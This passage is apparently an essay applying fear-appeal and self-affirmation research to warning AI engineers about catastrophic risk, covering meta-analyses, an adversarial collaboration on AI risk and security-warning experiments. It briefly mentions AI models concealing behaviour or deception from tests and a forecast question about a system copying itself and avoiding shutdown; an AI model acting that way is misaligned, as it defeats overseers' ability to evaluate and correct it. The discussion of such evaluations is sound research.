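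Making a message more frightening did not help once it was already moderately frightening. That estimate comes from the 21 samples that tested at least three levels of fear, and their results varied too widely to conclude that intensity never matters. Intensity may also affect an individual differently than comparisons between groups suggest. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer experiments that exposed the same people to different levels of fear and found that persuasion rose and then fell, much as Janis had proposed. Comparing groups can miss this curve because the message that persuades one person most may barely worry someone else.

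The results on death and self-esteem are less reassuring than they first appeared. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a strict overlap rule to reject the prediction that mentioning death weakens advice that threatens self-esteem. Comparing the two estimates directly gives a gap of 0.59, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.15. But one of those estimates rests on only six samples, and the regressions that Tannenbaum and colleagues ran as a check gave the same result as their rule. Still, the estimate of −0.11 for messages that mention death has an interval wide enough to include a moderate backfire. Three of the samples were groups of people strongly committed to drink-driving. Two of these groups ended up with attitudes about one standard deviation further from the advice and the third hardly changed, but each had only 25 to 45 members. An engineer who is proud of building the world's most capable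 model and hears that it may kill everyone is in a similar position to these drivers, except that most people admire the engineer's work.

The effect also rose by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points more women in a sample. The average sample was 66% female. In a team that is 20% female, the same slope would put the effect at about 0.15, meaning a 54% chance that a warned person outscores an unwarned one. That is an extrapolation, and gender may not be the cause, since women in several of the all-female samples were warned about breast cancer, which has a well-known form of screening.

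### Do warnings without a remedy backfire?

Practitioners disagree about fear appeals as much as researchers do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) notes that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics often conflate the claim that a warning without an efficacy statement works less well, or not at all, with the claim that it has the opposite of its intended effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues separated the two, and their data supported only the first, because the 154 samples without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect of 0.21, with an interval well above zero.

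Peters and colleagues think most of those experiments cannot settle the matter. Witte's model concerns the combination of threat and efficacy, so in their view a proper test has to vary both in the same experiment and measure behaviour, not just opinions or plans. Only six studies met these conditions. In them, threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but made no significant difference when efficacy was low. Efficacy mattered only when threat was high, but the effect was then large (*d* = 0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a threatening message until a pilot study has shown that it raises efficacy. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, went further and argued that the existing evidence, properly read, does not support fear appeals.

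A defender of fear appeals can reply that failing to find an effect in only six studies does not show that there is none. More importantly, the result of Peters and colleagues is what one would expect if warnings without efficacy were useless rather than harmful. Critics answer that a positive average may depend too heavily on attitudes and intentions, which are easy to change. They can point to another estimate by Peters and colleagues, reported by Bigsby and Albarracín, in which the overall effect of threat on behaviour across eight studies was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. After the 2018 article and the commentaries on it, the two sides agreed that threatening messages do little at best for people low in efficacy, unless something else raises it, but they still disagreed about whether such messages do harm.

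Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that people who read a message without an efficacy statement have no remedy in mind. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus already knows that vaccines exist and usually work, even if the leaflet doesn't mention them. The 154 samples therefore contain many people who had a remedy in mind. An engineer who reads that AI may cause human extinction knows of much less that could help. Finding out how she would react would require experiments on people who believe that nothing will work.

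The closest evidence comes from a small group of experiments in which the message cast doubt on its own advice. One message said that a person can catch HIV even while using a condom. Across 17 comparisons with this kind of negative information about the remedy, Bigsby and Albarracín found that the frightening message still had a positive average effect, 0.23. In eight comparisons, the message discouraged readers about both the remedy and their own abilities, and the average effect was 0.17. Bigsby and Albarracín had expected such messages to do harm, and they are cautious about the result, partly because researchers may have written the frightening version more persuasively in other ways.

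Some individual experiments look like the backfire that Witte's model predicts. In one, people received a message about bulimia that urged them to seek help, and the researchers later asked whether they had. The frightening version did much better than the comparison when the message described talking to a helper as easy (1.40), but worse when it described the conversation as difficult (−0.60). Each figure comes from only 22 people, though, so the negative result could easily be chance. With enough experiments this small, some will show a backfire even if warnings never cause one.

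A message can work on average and still produce defensive reactions. Witte and Allen found that frightening messages increased both acceptance and defensive responses such as avoidance, and that defensive responses were greatest when a strong warning came with low efficacy. Suppose such a warning leads five engineers out of a hundred to start testing for concealed behaviour and ten others to stop reading about AI risk. Researchers who measured only testing would count the warning as a success. De Hoog and colleagues suggested that defensiveness can also help a message, because a frightened person wants the recommended action to work and so may judge the arguments for it favourably. If that is right, an engineer might adopt a safety method too readily because believing in it is a relief.

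Since 2023, researchers have pooled more evidence on defensive reactions. In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), anger at a message was associated with lower persuasion across 42 studies (*r* = −0.23), as were hostile thoughts about it across 39 (*r* = −0.18). These correlations are modest, so people can resent a message and still follow some of its advice. Messages about what people would lose by not acting provoked no more anger or resistance than messages about what they would gain by acting. This is somewhat reassuring for people who write warnings, since fear appeals are messages about loss. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies on another possible cause of resistance, language that threatens the reader's freedom to choose. An engineer who resents being told that he must quit might be reacting to the word "must" rather than to the danger.

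People may avoid information about risks more because there is too much of it than because they despair. Liu and Chen (2024) combined 52 articles on why people avoid such information. People who believed in their own efficacy avoided it slightly less (*r* = −0.11), while those who felt overloaded with information avoided it considerably more (*r* = 0.30). An engineer who mutes the safety channel may simply have too many messages to read. Correlations cannot show which came first, though, and people who already want to avoid a subject may be quicker to say there is too much to read about it.

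Two recent studies show how hard it is to test the model on a danger people are living through. *Is the avoidance group truly defensive?* (2024) surveyed people twice during a public health crisis. Those who saw a high risk but had less faith in their efficacy were more likely to take protective steps later, the opposite of what Witte's model predicts. Because this was a survey, something else about these people may explain the result. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022) was an experiment in which about 370 people read articles that varied both threat and efficacy. The frightening article barely raised their sense of threat, from 16.5 to 16.9 on the researchers' scale. Their belief in the remedies did not rise either, and their intentions did not change. Most participants had presumably made up their minds about COVID beforehand,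 as many AI engineers have about extinction.

On current evidence, a warning that offers engineers no remedy is more likely to have no effect than to drive them into denial. This conclusion is tentative because the people studied could usually think of something to do about the threat, and the averages could hide a minority who reacted badly.

### Trust in the remedy or trust in oneself

Witte's model requires both response efficacy and self-efficacy, but Bigsby and Albarracín found a benefit only from information about response efficacy. Messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention it. Information about self-efficacy made no detectable difference: the average effect was 0.29 with it and 0.31 without it.

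They also examined the 19 comparisons between frightening messages with and without added efficacy information. Adding it had an average effect size of 0.79, far larger than the usual effect of fear and close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour. The effect was 0.73 when messages told readers only that the recommended action works, and 0.81 when they also told readers they could carry it out. That difference could easily be due to chance.

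Other meta-analyses found a larger role for self-efficacy. When Bigsby and Albarracín converted Witte and Allen's results to the same scale, the effects on behaviour were 0.26 for response efficacy statements and 0.25 for self-efficacy statements. Sheeran and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 when an intervention raised only people's belief that the remedy works, but 0.98 when it also raised their belief that they could carry it out. These figures come from eight and seven comparisons respectively, and not all of the interventions were fear appeals.

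The findings may be compatible, because Sheeran and colleagues looked at beliefs that had risen, while Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what a message contained. Self-efficacy could matter a great deal and still be hard to raise with a sentence such as "It'll be easy, don't worry." Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy messages may have been weaker than the others.

This question remains open because only one experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied the two kinds of information separately. In it, 160 women took part in a test of a message about exercise and heart disease. Some read that people have a natural urge to be active and would find it easy to start, some read that exercise prevents heart attacks, some read both and some read neither. By Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures, the threatening message had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read neither,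 and no positive effect (−0.11) on those who read only that they would find exercise easy. No theory predicts that pattern, and it may be due to chance, since each figure is based on 40 women.

For engineers, response efficacy looks like the more promising target. Most of them know they could run a safety test but doubt whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. A claim that it would is also the hardest kind to support, because AI safety tests have no record comparable to a vaccine's.

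Leaving out the threat may sometimes work best. Bigsby and Albarracín describe an experiment by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier in which men who thought they knew the subject well responded better to a message about the remedy alone than to the same message with a strong or weak threat added. Women who thought they knew it well responded about equally with or without the threat. Many AI engineers are men, and many think they know a lot about AI. If the finding extends to them, a message such as "here is a test that catches concealed behaviour" could work better without a paragraph about extinction before it.

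### From students to engineers

The people in these experiments were mostly young and mostly women. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, and the average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for the general population. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect fear appeals to affect engineers more than students. In Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, the average sample was 74% female, and four-fifths of the messages were about health.

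The few messages about collective dangers had small effects. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for environmental and social topics, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. An effect of 0.06 means a 52% chance that a warned person scores higher than an unwarned one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category, perhaps partly because they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. Either figure is a better starting point for AI than the cancer result, because no one can avert climate change or an AI catastrophe through a simple individual step like seeing a doctor.

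Who is threatened may also matter. In one 1965 experiment in the collection, the effect was −0.52 when the warning described a threat to the listener, 0.84 when the threat was to the listener's family and 0.01 when it was to the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so this is very weak evidence, and later researchers have rarely followed it up. A warning about human extinction covers all three groups, but its writer can choose which to emphasise.

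Frightening people is much easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that road-safety messages raised fear strongly (*r* = 0.64). But in the larger meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, driving messages had an average effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an interval that included zero. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reports that fear appeals generally made people look for more information and talk to others about vaccination, but had less effect on what they planned to do. An alarmed engineer might likewise discuss AI risk with colleagues but keep working on the same project.

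Researchers also measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four-fifths of the samples, judging by how Tannenbaum and colleagues coded them. An engineer who decides to do safety work after a warning has to keep to that decision for months, through deadlines and reorganisations. The averages don't show whether the effect of a single message lasts that long.

Engineers at the leading laboratories have also heard these warnings many times, often from their own chief executives. Tannenbaum and colleagues thought a warning from a company with something to gain might persuade less than one from a respected public body, but too few experiments described the source for them to check. They did not pool results on repetition either, but their table includes three small studies of it, all of which suggest that repeating a message weakens its effect. In one, the effect fell from 0.22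 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each figure comes from 30 people or fewer, so the decline may be due to chance.

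## Telling denial from reasoned disagreement

Suppose an engineer hears another warning about extinction and goes back to training the same model. She may be trying not to feel afraid, she may have found the argument weak, or she may have accepted it but seen nothing useful to do. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, and asking her doesn't settle the matter, because she would call the argument flawed whether she was frightened or had found real flaws.

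If every rejection of a warning is classed as denial, and so as fear control, no engineer's reaction could ever be evidence against Witte's model. The label also gives whoever issues a warning an excuse to ignore objections by treating each one as a symptom of denial. Sceptics can likewise dismiss alarmed colleagues by attributing all their views to vanity or a taste for drama.

Denial is a matter of motive, so to detect it, researchers have to vary how much people want a warning to be false while keeping the evidence the same. Psychologists have tried this in several experiments, mostly about health.

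### Coffee drinkers and caffeine

One method is to give the same message to people with different amounts at stake. In 1962 Janis and Terwilliger found that heavy smokers were more likely than other people to reject a message linking smoking to cancer. But heavy smokers already had different beliefs about tobacco, so later experimenters chose dangers that few people had an opinion about. *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000) describes a 1986 experiment in which Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle invented an enzyme deficiency and led some participants to think they had it. Those participants rated the deficiency as less serious than the others did.

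In 1987 Ziva Kunda gave people an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which it presented as a precursor to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine believed the link less than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men, who had the same beliefs beforehand but were not at risk.

Liberman and Chaiken repeated the comparison in 1992 with women who did or did not drink coffee, and also looked at how they processed the article. The coffee drinkers were more critical of the parts that linked caffeine to the disease. They showed their bias by carefully criticizing the claims they disliked, not by skimming or ignoring the article. A detailed technical rebuttal from an engineer therefore doesn't prove an open mind, and technical training may even make a one-sided rebuttal easier to write.

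The people in these experiments may still have been reasoning from evidence rather than denying a danger. A woman who has drunk coffee for ten years and feels well has some weak evidence that coffee is harmless. Someone who feels healthy after learning that she has an enzyme deficiency might reasonably conclude that it is mild. A better test would change people's motive for denial without telling them anything about the danger.

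### Affirming an unrelated value

Self-affirmation comes close to this. According to Steele's theory, people want to see themselves as moral and capable, and resist information that threatens this image. If so, reminding someone of something else she values should make the threatening information easier to accept, even though the reminder contains no information about caffeine.

Sherman and his colleagues tested this on 60 women at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. The women ranked five kinds of value, such as religious, political and aesthetic, and read the caffeine article. Half of them then filled in a questionnaire about their most important value, and the other half about their least important. All of them then rated how much they accepted the article's conclusions on a 9-point scale.

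| Average acceptance | Least important value | Most important value |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 4.15 | 7.23 |
| Others | 6.22 | 5.81 |

Affirmation removed the coffee drinkers' resistance and made them more accepting than the other women. A second experiment, with 61 sexually active students, also recorded behaviour. Before watching a video about young people with AIDS, half of the students wrote about a value that mattered to them, and the rest wrote about a less important one. Afterwards, 50% of the first group bought condoms, compared with 25% of the second.

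However, the caffeine article was misleading. After the experiment, Sherman and his colleagues told the women that research on caffeine and breast cancer was inconclusive and contradictory. The defensive coffee drinkers, who were mildly sceptical, were arguably closer to the truth than the affirmed ones. So even if an engineer has a motive for rejecting a warning, the warning may still be wrong.

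The effect on the coffee drinkers was also unusually large, about *d* = 2.2 if the affirmed and unaffirmed groups were similar in size. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) pooled 144 tests and found much smaller average effects.

| Outcome | Tests | People | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
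| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

With an effect of 0.17, an affirmed person has about a 55% chance of accepting the message more than an unaffirmed person does. Either defensiveness accounts for only a little of the resistance to these messages, or affirmation removes only some of the defensiveness.

Affirmation has a larger average effect on behaviour than on acceptance, though one would expect it to change acceptance at least as much if it worked simply by reducing denial. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Still, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that larger effects on intentions did not predict larger effects on behaviour. Affirmation may change behaviour through some process that has little to do with what people believe.

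The exercise can also make some people less receptive. In *Understanding self-affirmation effects*, affirmed people with low self-esteem accepted a health message less than unaffirmed people did, while affirmed people with high self-esteem accepted it more. The evidence makes affirmation a reasonable test for groups but a poor one for individuals. A researcher who compared a hundred affirmed engineers with a hundred unaffirmed ones in a laboratory might learn something about denial, but could not tell which engineers were in denial.

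Defensive people may misjudge remedies as well as dangers. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* reports that people for whom a health message about caffeine was relevant gave lower ratings of the danger, the recommended action and their own ability to take it. Prompting them to reconsider caffeine's consequences reduced this defensiveness. In Witte's model, low efficacy causes fear control, but here defensiveness may be causing the low efficacy ratings. An engineer's claim that no safety test could help may therefore come from examining the tests or from wanting a comfortable reason not to run them.

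### Not wanting to know

Refusing to look at evidence seems a clearer sign of a motive than rejecting it, because nobody can judge evidence they haven't seen. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Lisa Moussaoui and two colleagues gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross online course about unhealthy habits. One version described only the threat. The other two added advice on how to change, either before or after the threat. Which version people took made no detectable difference to their beliefs, defensiveness or intentions.

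Moussaoui and her colleagues then looked at how three defensive reactions were related to the intention to change. Intentions were much weaker among people who did not want to think about the threat (*r* = −0.52) and somewhat weaker among those who explained it away, for example by expecting doctors to find a cure (*r* = −0.25). Only the first link remained once they took the other measures into account. These are correlations, so people who had already decided not to change may not have wanted to think about the subject.

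The third reaction was denial, measured by asking people whether the information was exaggerated. People with higher denial scores had slightly stronger intentions to change (*r* = 0.14), which would be strange if the scale worked. But the average denial score was 3.86 out of 5 in a group that took the threat very seriously, so high scores may have meant less denial. The scale was also unreliable and rested on two questions. More fundamentally, a warning may well be exaggerated, so asking people whether it is can't distinguish denial from reasoned disagreement.

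If an engineer does avoid the subject, a more frightening warning is probably the wrong response. *Effects of affective states on colorectal cancer screening health message persuasion* (2025) suggests that people who avoid information about cancer might respond better to messages without emotional appeals, including appeals to excitement. Affirmation may also help, since *Do Negative Self-Evaluative Emotions Enhance Healthier Food Choices?* cites earlier research in which affirmation reduced avoidance of health information.

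### Eight weeks of argument about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about catastrophic AI risk. It reports an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with exceptional forecasting records. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

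The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and proposed about 250 pieces of evidence that might matter. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and both had to summarise the other's view.

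| Group median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
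| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Argument caused little of even the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

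People who are worried about AI often think sceptics have not understood the case, and there is some evidence for this among AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could summarise the opposing arguments well, and hardly changed their views. Explaining the arguments to an engineer who doesn't know them is still worthwhile, but she may understand them and remain unconvinced.

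These sceptics do not look like deniers either. They spent 80 hours on the risk, which people in denial would be unlikely to do. They also named evidence that would worry them more, and several thought that even a 1% risk was far too high. Most of them did not build AI for a living, so believing in the danger would not have threatened their careers or made them feel responsible for it. In this they resemble the men in Kunda's experiment. If people with so little motive for denial can put the risk near 0.1%, an engineer's low estimate is not in itself a sign of denial, although her reasons may differ from theirs.

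The result should bother sceptics just as much. The concerned participants faced eleven capable opponents and still ended with a median of 20%, so their concern can't be put down to never having heard a good counterargument. The two groups' final medians differ by a factor of more than 150, so at least one group is badly wrong about something, but their long engagement gave neither group a reason to assume that the other was the one in error.

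Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. People with such different assumptions can both reason well and still barely converge. But the study does not rule out motivated reasoning. It found that news of peers changing their minds would be highly informative to members of both groups, which could reflect conformity or a sensible inference that the peers had learned something. The study was also small and chose participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how often engineers would change their minds.

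Events may narrow the disagreement more than further debate would. One of the best questions the participants identified was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

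Some forecasts of slow AI progress are already out of date. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts said 2030. AFP reported in July 2026, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores. Mathematical skill doesn't make a system dangerous, but a sceptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

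### Three popular objections

If some sceptics are reasoning rather than denying, their arguments deserve an answer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three sceptical arguments that often appear in the media.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias, while attracting investment and giving technology executives more say over regulation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist but find the claim largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, American politicians kept passing laws about deepfakes, and interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. Even if the claim were true, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction but would not make extinction less likely.

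Another argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human recklessness, malice or carelessness, and that because people should guard against these anyway, they have little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that preventing human mistakes would remove many serious risks. But they reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the argument is true but uninformative, and that one may have to study takeovers to learn which mistakes matter. An engineer convinced by the original argument could still do much protective work, because careless testing and hasty releases are human failings.

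The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system: they can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are unreliable because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. A sceptic might object that this definition assumes the machine would win. Swoboda and colleagues consider not building such a system the most promising option, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

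They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to take existential risk less seriously. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published that letter, so they are not neutral judges. They also chose arguments for their popularity, so their conclusion does not cover the better ones that sceptics raised in the adversarial collaboration, including the difficulty of killing every human being and the poor record of long theoretical arguments as forecasts.

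A weak argument is poor evidence of denial, since people often defend a reasonable opinion badly. Asking an engineer exactly where she disagrees is more useful. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If an engineer can say which premise she rejects, her colleagues can check her objection.

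### Signs of defensiveness in both camps

The research suggests four signs to look for. Each can appear in people who accept warnings as well as those who reject them, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | In someone who rejects warnings | In someone who accepts them | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven standards of proof | Believes a worrying test of a competitor's model but picks apart the same test of her own | Repeats an alarming result at once but demands the raw data behind a reassuring one | Surprising results deserve extra checking |
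| No evidence would change her mind | Calls every dangerous behaviour a bug | Takes bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment | She has never thought about the question |
| Selective avoidance | Skips the alarming parts of a risk report | Skips the reassuring parts | She has too much to read |
| Change after affirmation | Becomes less dismissive | Becomes less certain of catastrophe | Affirmation may make people more agreeable |

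Uneven standards are most revealing when people see the same evidence and differ only in their stake in it, as the men and women in Kunda's study did. Before anyone runs a test, a manager could ask an engineer whether she trusts it and whether she would trust it equally on another company's model. If she objects to the method only after her own model fails, her objection might still be correct, but it deserves less weight.

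Probability theory helps with the question of what would change someone's mind. Let *U* be an AI catastrophe and *C* some finding that might turn up. A consistent person's present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a certain finding. The finding would raise her estimate to 3.37%, so its absence has to lower it to 0.41%. The same rule applies to an engineer who is convinced of the danger. If catching a model in deception would make her more worried, then searching seriously and finding none must make her less worried, even if only slightly because the model might be hiding it.

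A laboratory could use affirmation to look for denial among its staff as a group. All the engineers would read a warning about their own model, but half would first write about a value unrelated to AI. If their scepticism was defensive, the affirmed half should accept the warning more than the other half, while affirmation should make little difference to staff who had no part in the model. The test should also include a warning with a serious known flaw. If affirmed engineers were also more accepting of that warning, as the coffee drinkers were of the misleading article, affirmation would have reduced their resistance without improving their judgment.

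*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) examined political ideology in two American studies with 6,181 participants. It defined rigidity as a failure to update beliefs on evidence, a standard that applies equally to left and right. People who accept warnings about AI also have things to protect. A safety researcher's salary, friendships and sense of purpose may all depend on the danger being real, so news that alignment is easier than expected could threaten her much as the caffeine article threatened the coffee drinkers. Sherman and colleagues cite research in which affirmation made people less inclined to defend a strongly held belief against opposing arguments, so affirmation might also help her take the good news seriously.

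## Experiments on security warnings to employees and software developers

Employers often warn their staff about hackers, malicious software and careless handling of data. An employee who ignores such a warning can expose customers and colleagues to harm, so she resembles an AI engineer more than a coffee drinker reading about caffeine does. Wall and Buche (2017) point out in *To Fear or Not to Fear?* that most studies of security warnings measured people's intentions, and few measured their behavior. Researchers also looked almost exclusively at danger control, so there is little evidence on whether security warnings cause denial or avoidance.

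### A university's email about spyware

*Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (Johnston and Warkentin, 2010) tested a warning about spyware, software that can install itself on a computer without the owner's consent, on 275 staff, faculty and students at a university. An email from the computing office warned that 91% of home computers had spyware, that it could lead to identity theft, and that ordinary anti-virus programs were useless against it. The email recommended anti-spyware software, which it described as proven, easy to install and free on the university's website. The warning therefore had all four parts of a fear appeal, and readers could act on it within minutes.

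In *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, Samtani, Zhu and Yu (2019) repeated the experiment with 276 online workers, paying each 50 cents. In both studies, the largest group rated its beliefs from 1 to 5 before and after reading the message.

| Belief | University, before and after | Online workers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.60, 3.93 | 3.92, 4.04 |
| Susceptibility | 3.23, 3.69 | 3.21, 3.57 |
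| Response efficacy | 3.72, 4.08 | 4.22, 4.25 |
| Self-efficacy | 3.54, 3.75 | 3.89, 3.90 |

The message strengthened all four beliefs at the university. The online workers became more worried but hardly more confident, perhaps because they were already fairly confident.

The two studies disagree about whether a more serious threat weakens people's confidence. At the university, people who considered spyware more serious had less faith in the software (a path coefficient of −0.286) and in their own ability to use it (−0.437). A path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations one rating changes when another rises by one standard deviation. Response efficacy and self-efficacy in turn predicted the intention to use the software, with coefficients of 0.213 and 0.187. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the indirect effect of severity on intention:

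$$(-0.286 \times 0.213) + (-0.437 \times 0.187) \approx -0.14$$

Among the online workers, severity went with more confidence, and the same calculation gives

$$(0.32 \times 0.11) + (0.24 \times 0.33) \approx 0.11$$

If engineers resemble the university participants, a warning about extinction could make them doubt every available remedy. Samtani and colleagues suggest that the online workers may have been more comfortable with technology, so a serious threat strengthened their confidence. AI engineers might respond more like the online workers, but this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. The coefficients also come from people who had all read the same message, so they can't establish causation.

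### Intentions, fear and behaviour

Johnston and Warkentin asked people whether they planned to use anti-spyware software in the next three months, so their results don't show how many did. Boss, Galletta and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Users Have to Fear?*, followed computer users over time to see whether they backed up their data. Their version of protection motivation theory explained 36% of the variation in people's intentions to make backups, but intentions explained only 13% of the variation in actual backups. Adding fear appeals and past data loss to the model raised the 13% to 20%.

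In another experiment by the same team, students received a strong or weak warning about malicious software and could use a simulated anti-virus program. The team reported a highly significant difference in use between the two groups. Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, recalculated the difference from the published averages and found that 40% of one group and 38% of the other had used the program (*p* = 0.74). The groups had only 130 and 142 people, so a true difference of about ten percentage points in either direction would also fit the data. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the stronger warning changed behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

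Boss and colleagues also measured fear, which few security researchers had done. Siponen and colleagues doubt that they succeeded, because the questionnaire included statements such as "My computer might become slower due to malware", which people can agree with without feeling afraid. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which security threats did not activate the regions associated with fear. Someone who believes that AI will kill her children may be much more frightened than anyone in these experiments, and might react differently.

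Milder fear may still help. In a phishing experiment, 18% of people clicked on a link meant to steal their login details, and those who were more afraid clicked less often.

### Severe warnings in small print

The clearest effect on behaviour comes from an experiment on members of the public. Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022), in *When information security depends on font size*, told 1,486 people in the UK that they were comparing how easy two websites were to use. One was a fictitious sex-toy shop, chosen because visitors would probably care about privacy there. A banner asked participants to accept or decline cookies, the files websites use to track visitors.

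Some banners also carried a warning in red that recommended pressing "Decline". The severe version of this warning stated that the site recorded visitors' mouse movements and keystrokes and shared the recordings with other companies. The mild version described something harmless. Each version appeared in small or large print.

| Warning | Visitors who declined cookies |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Harmless, small print | Not reliably different from no warning |
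| Severe, small print | 40% |
| Harmless, large print | 42% |
| Severe, large print | 61% |

The rise from 22% to 61% equals a *d* of about 0.9, roughly three times the average effect in the general meta-analyses. Declining cookies took one click, the same as accepting them, and it dealt with the problem immediately, which most AI safety work does not.

Large print made a harmless warning about as effective as a severe one in small print, so visitors were evidently influenced by how noticeable the warning was as well as by what it described. A laboratory could get more engineers to run a test by displaying its warnings prominently, but this would work for unnecessary tests too. The effect might also wear off. Ebert and colleagues cite research showing that people respond less to warnings they see repeatedly, and may ignore a new warning that resembles old ones. Changing a warning's appearance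 reduces this problem.

One protective click also doesn't show what people will do over several months. In *Cyber Security Fear Appeals*, Renaud and Dupuis (2019) found very few field tests of fear appeals and little evidence about their long-term effects. They mention "Scared Straight", a programme that took troubled teenagers to meet prison inmates. It looked successful at first, but later studies found that it did harm.

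### Threat, efficacy and the rewards of doing nothing

*A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 92 studies on protection motivation in security. *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) combines 383 studies and also covers fear and the rewards of carrying on as before.

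| Belief | Mou and colleagues | Lowry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Predicts the intention to act | Threat matters, but less than efficacy |
| Susceptibility | Mixed results | Threat matters, but less than efficacy |
| Response efficacy and self-efficacy | Largest average effects on behaviour | Stronger than threat |
| Response costs | No support | Ineffective as researchers currently measure them |
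| Rewards of not acting | Not among the theory's five predictors they tested | Strongly reduce protection motivation and increase defensive motivation |

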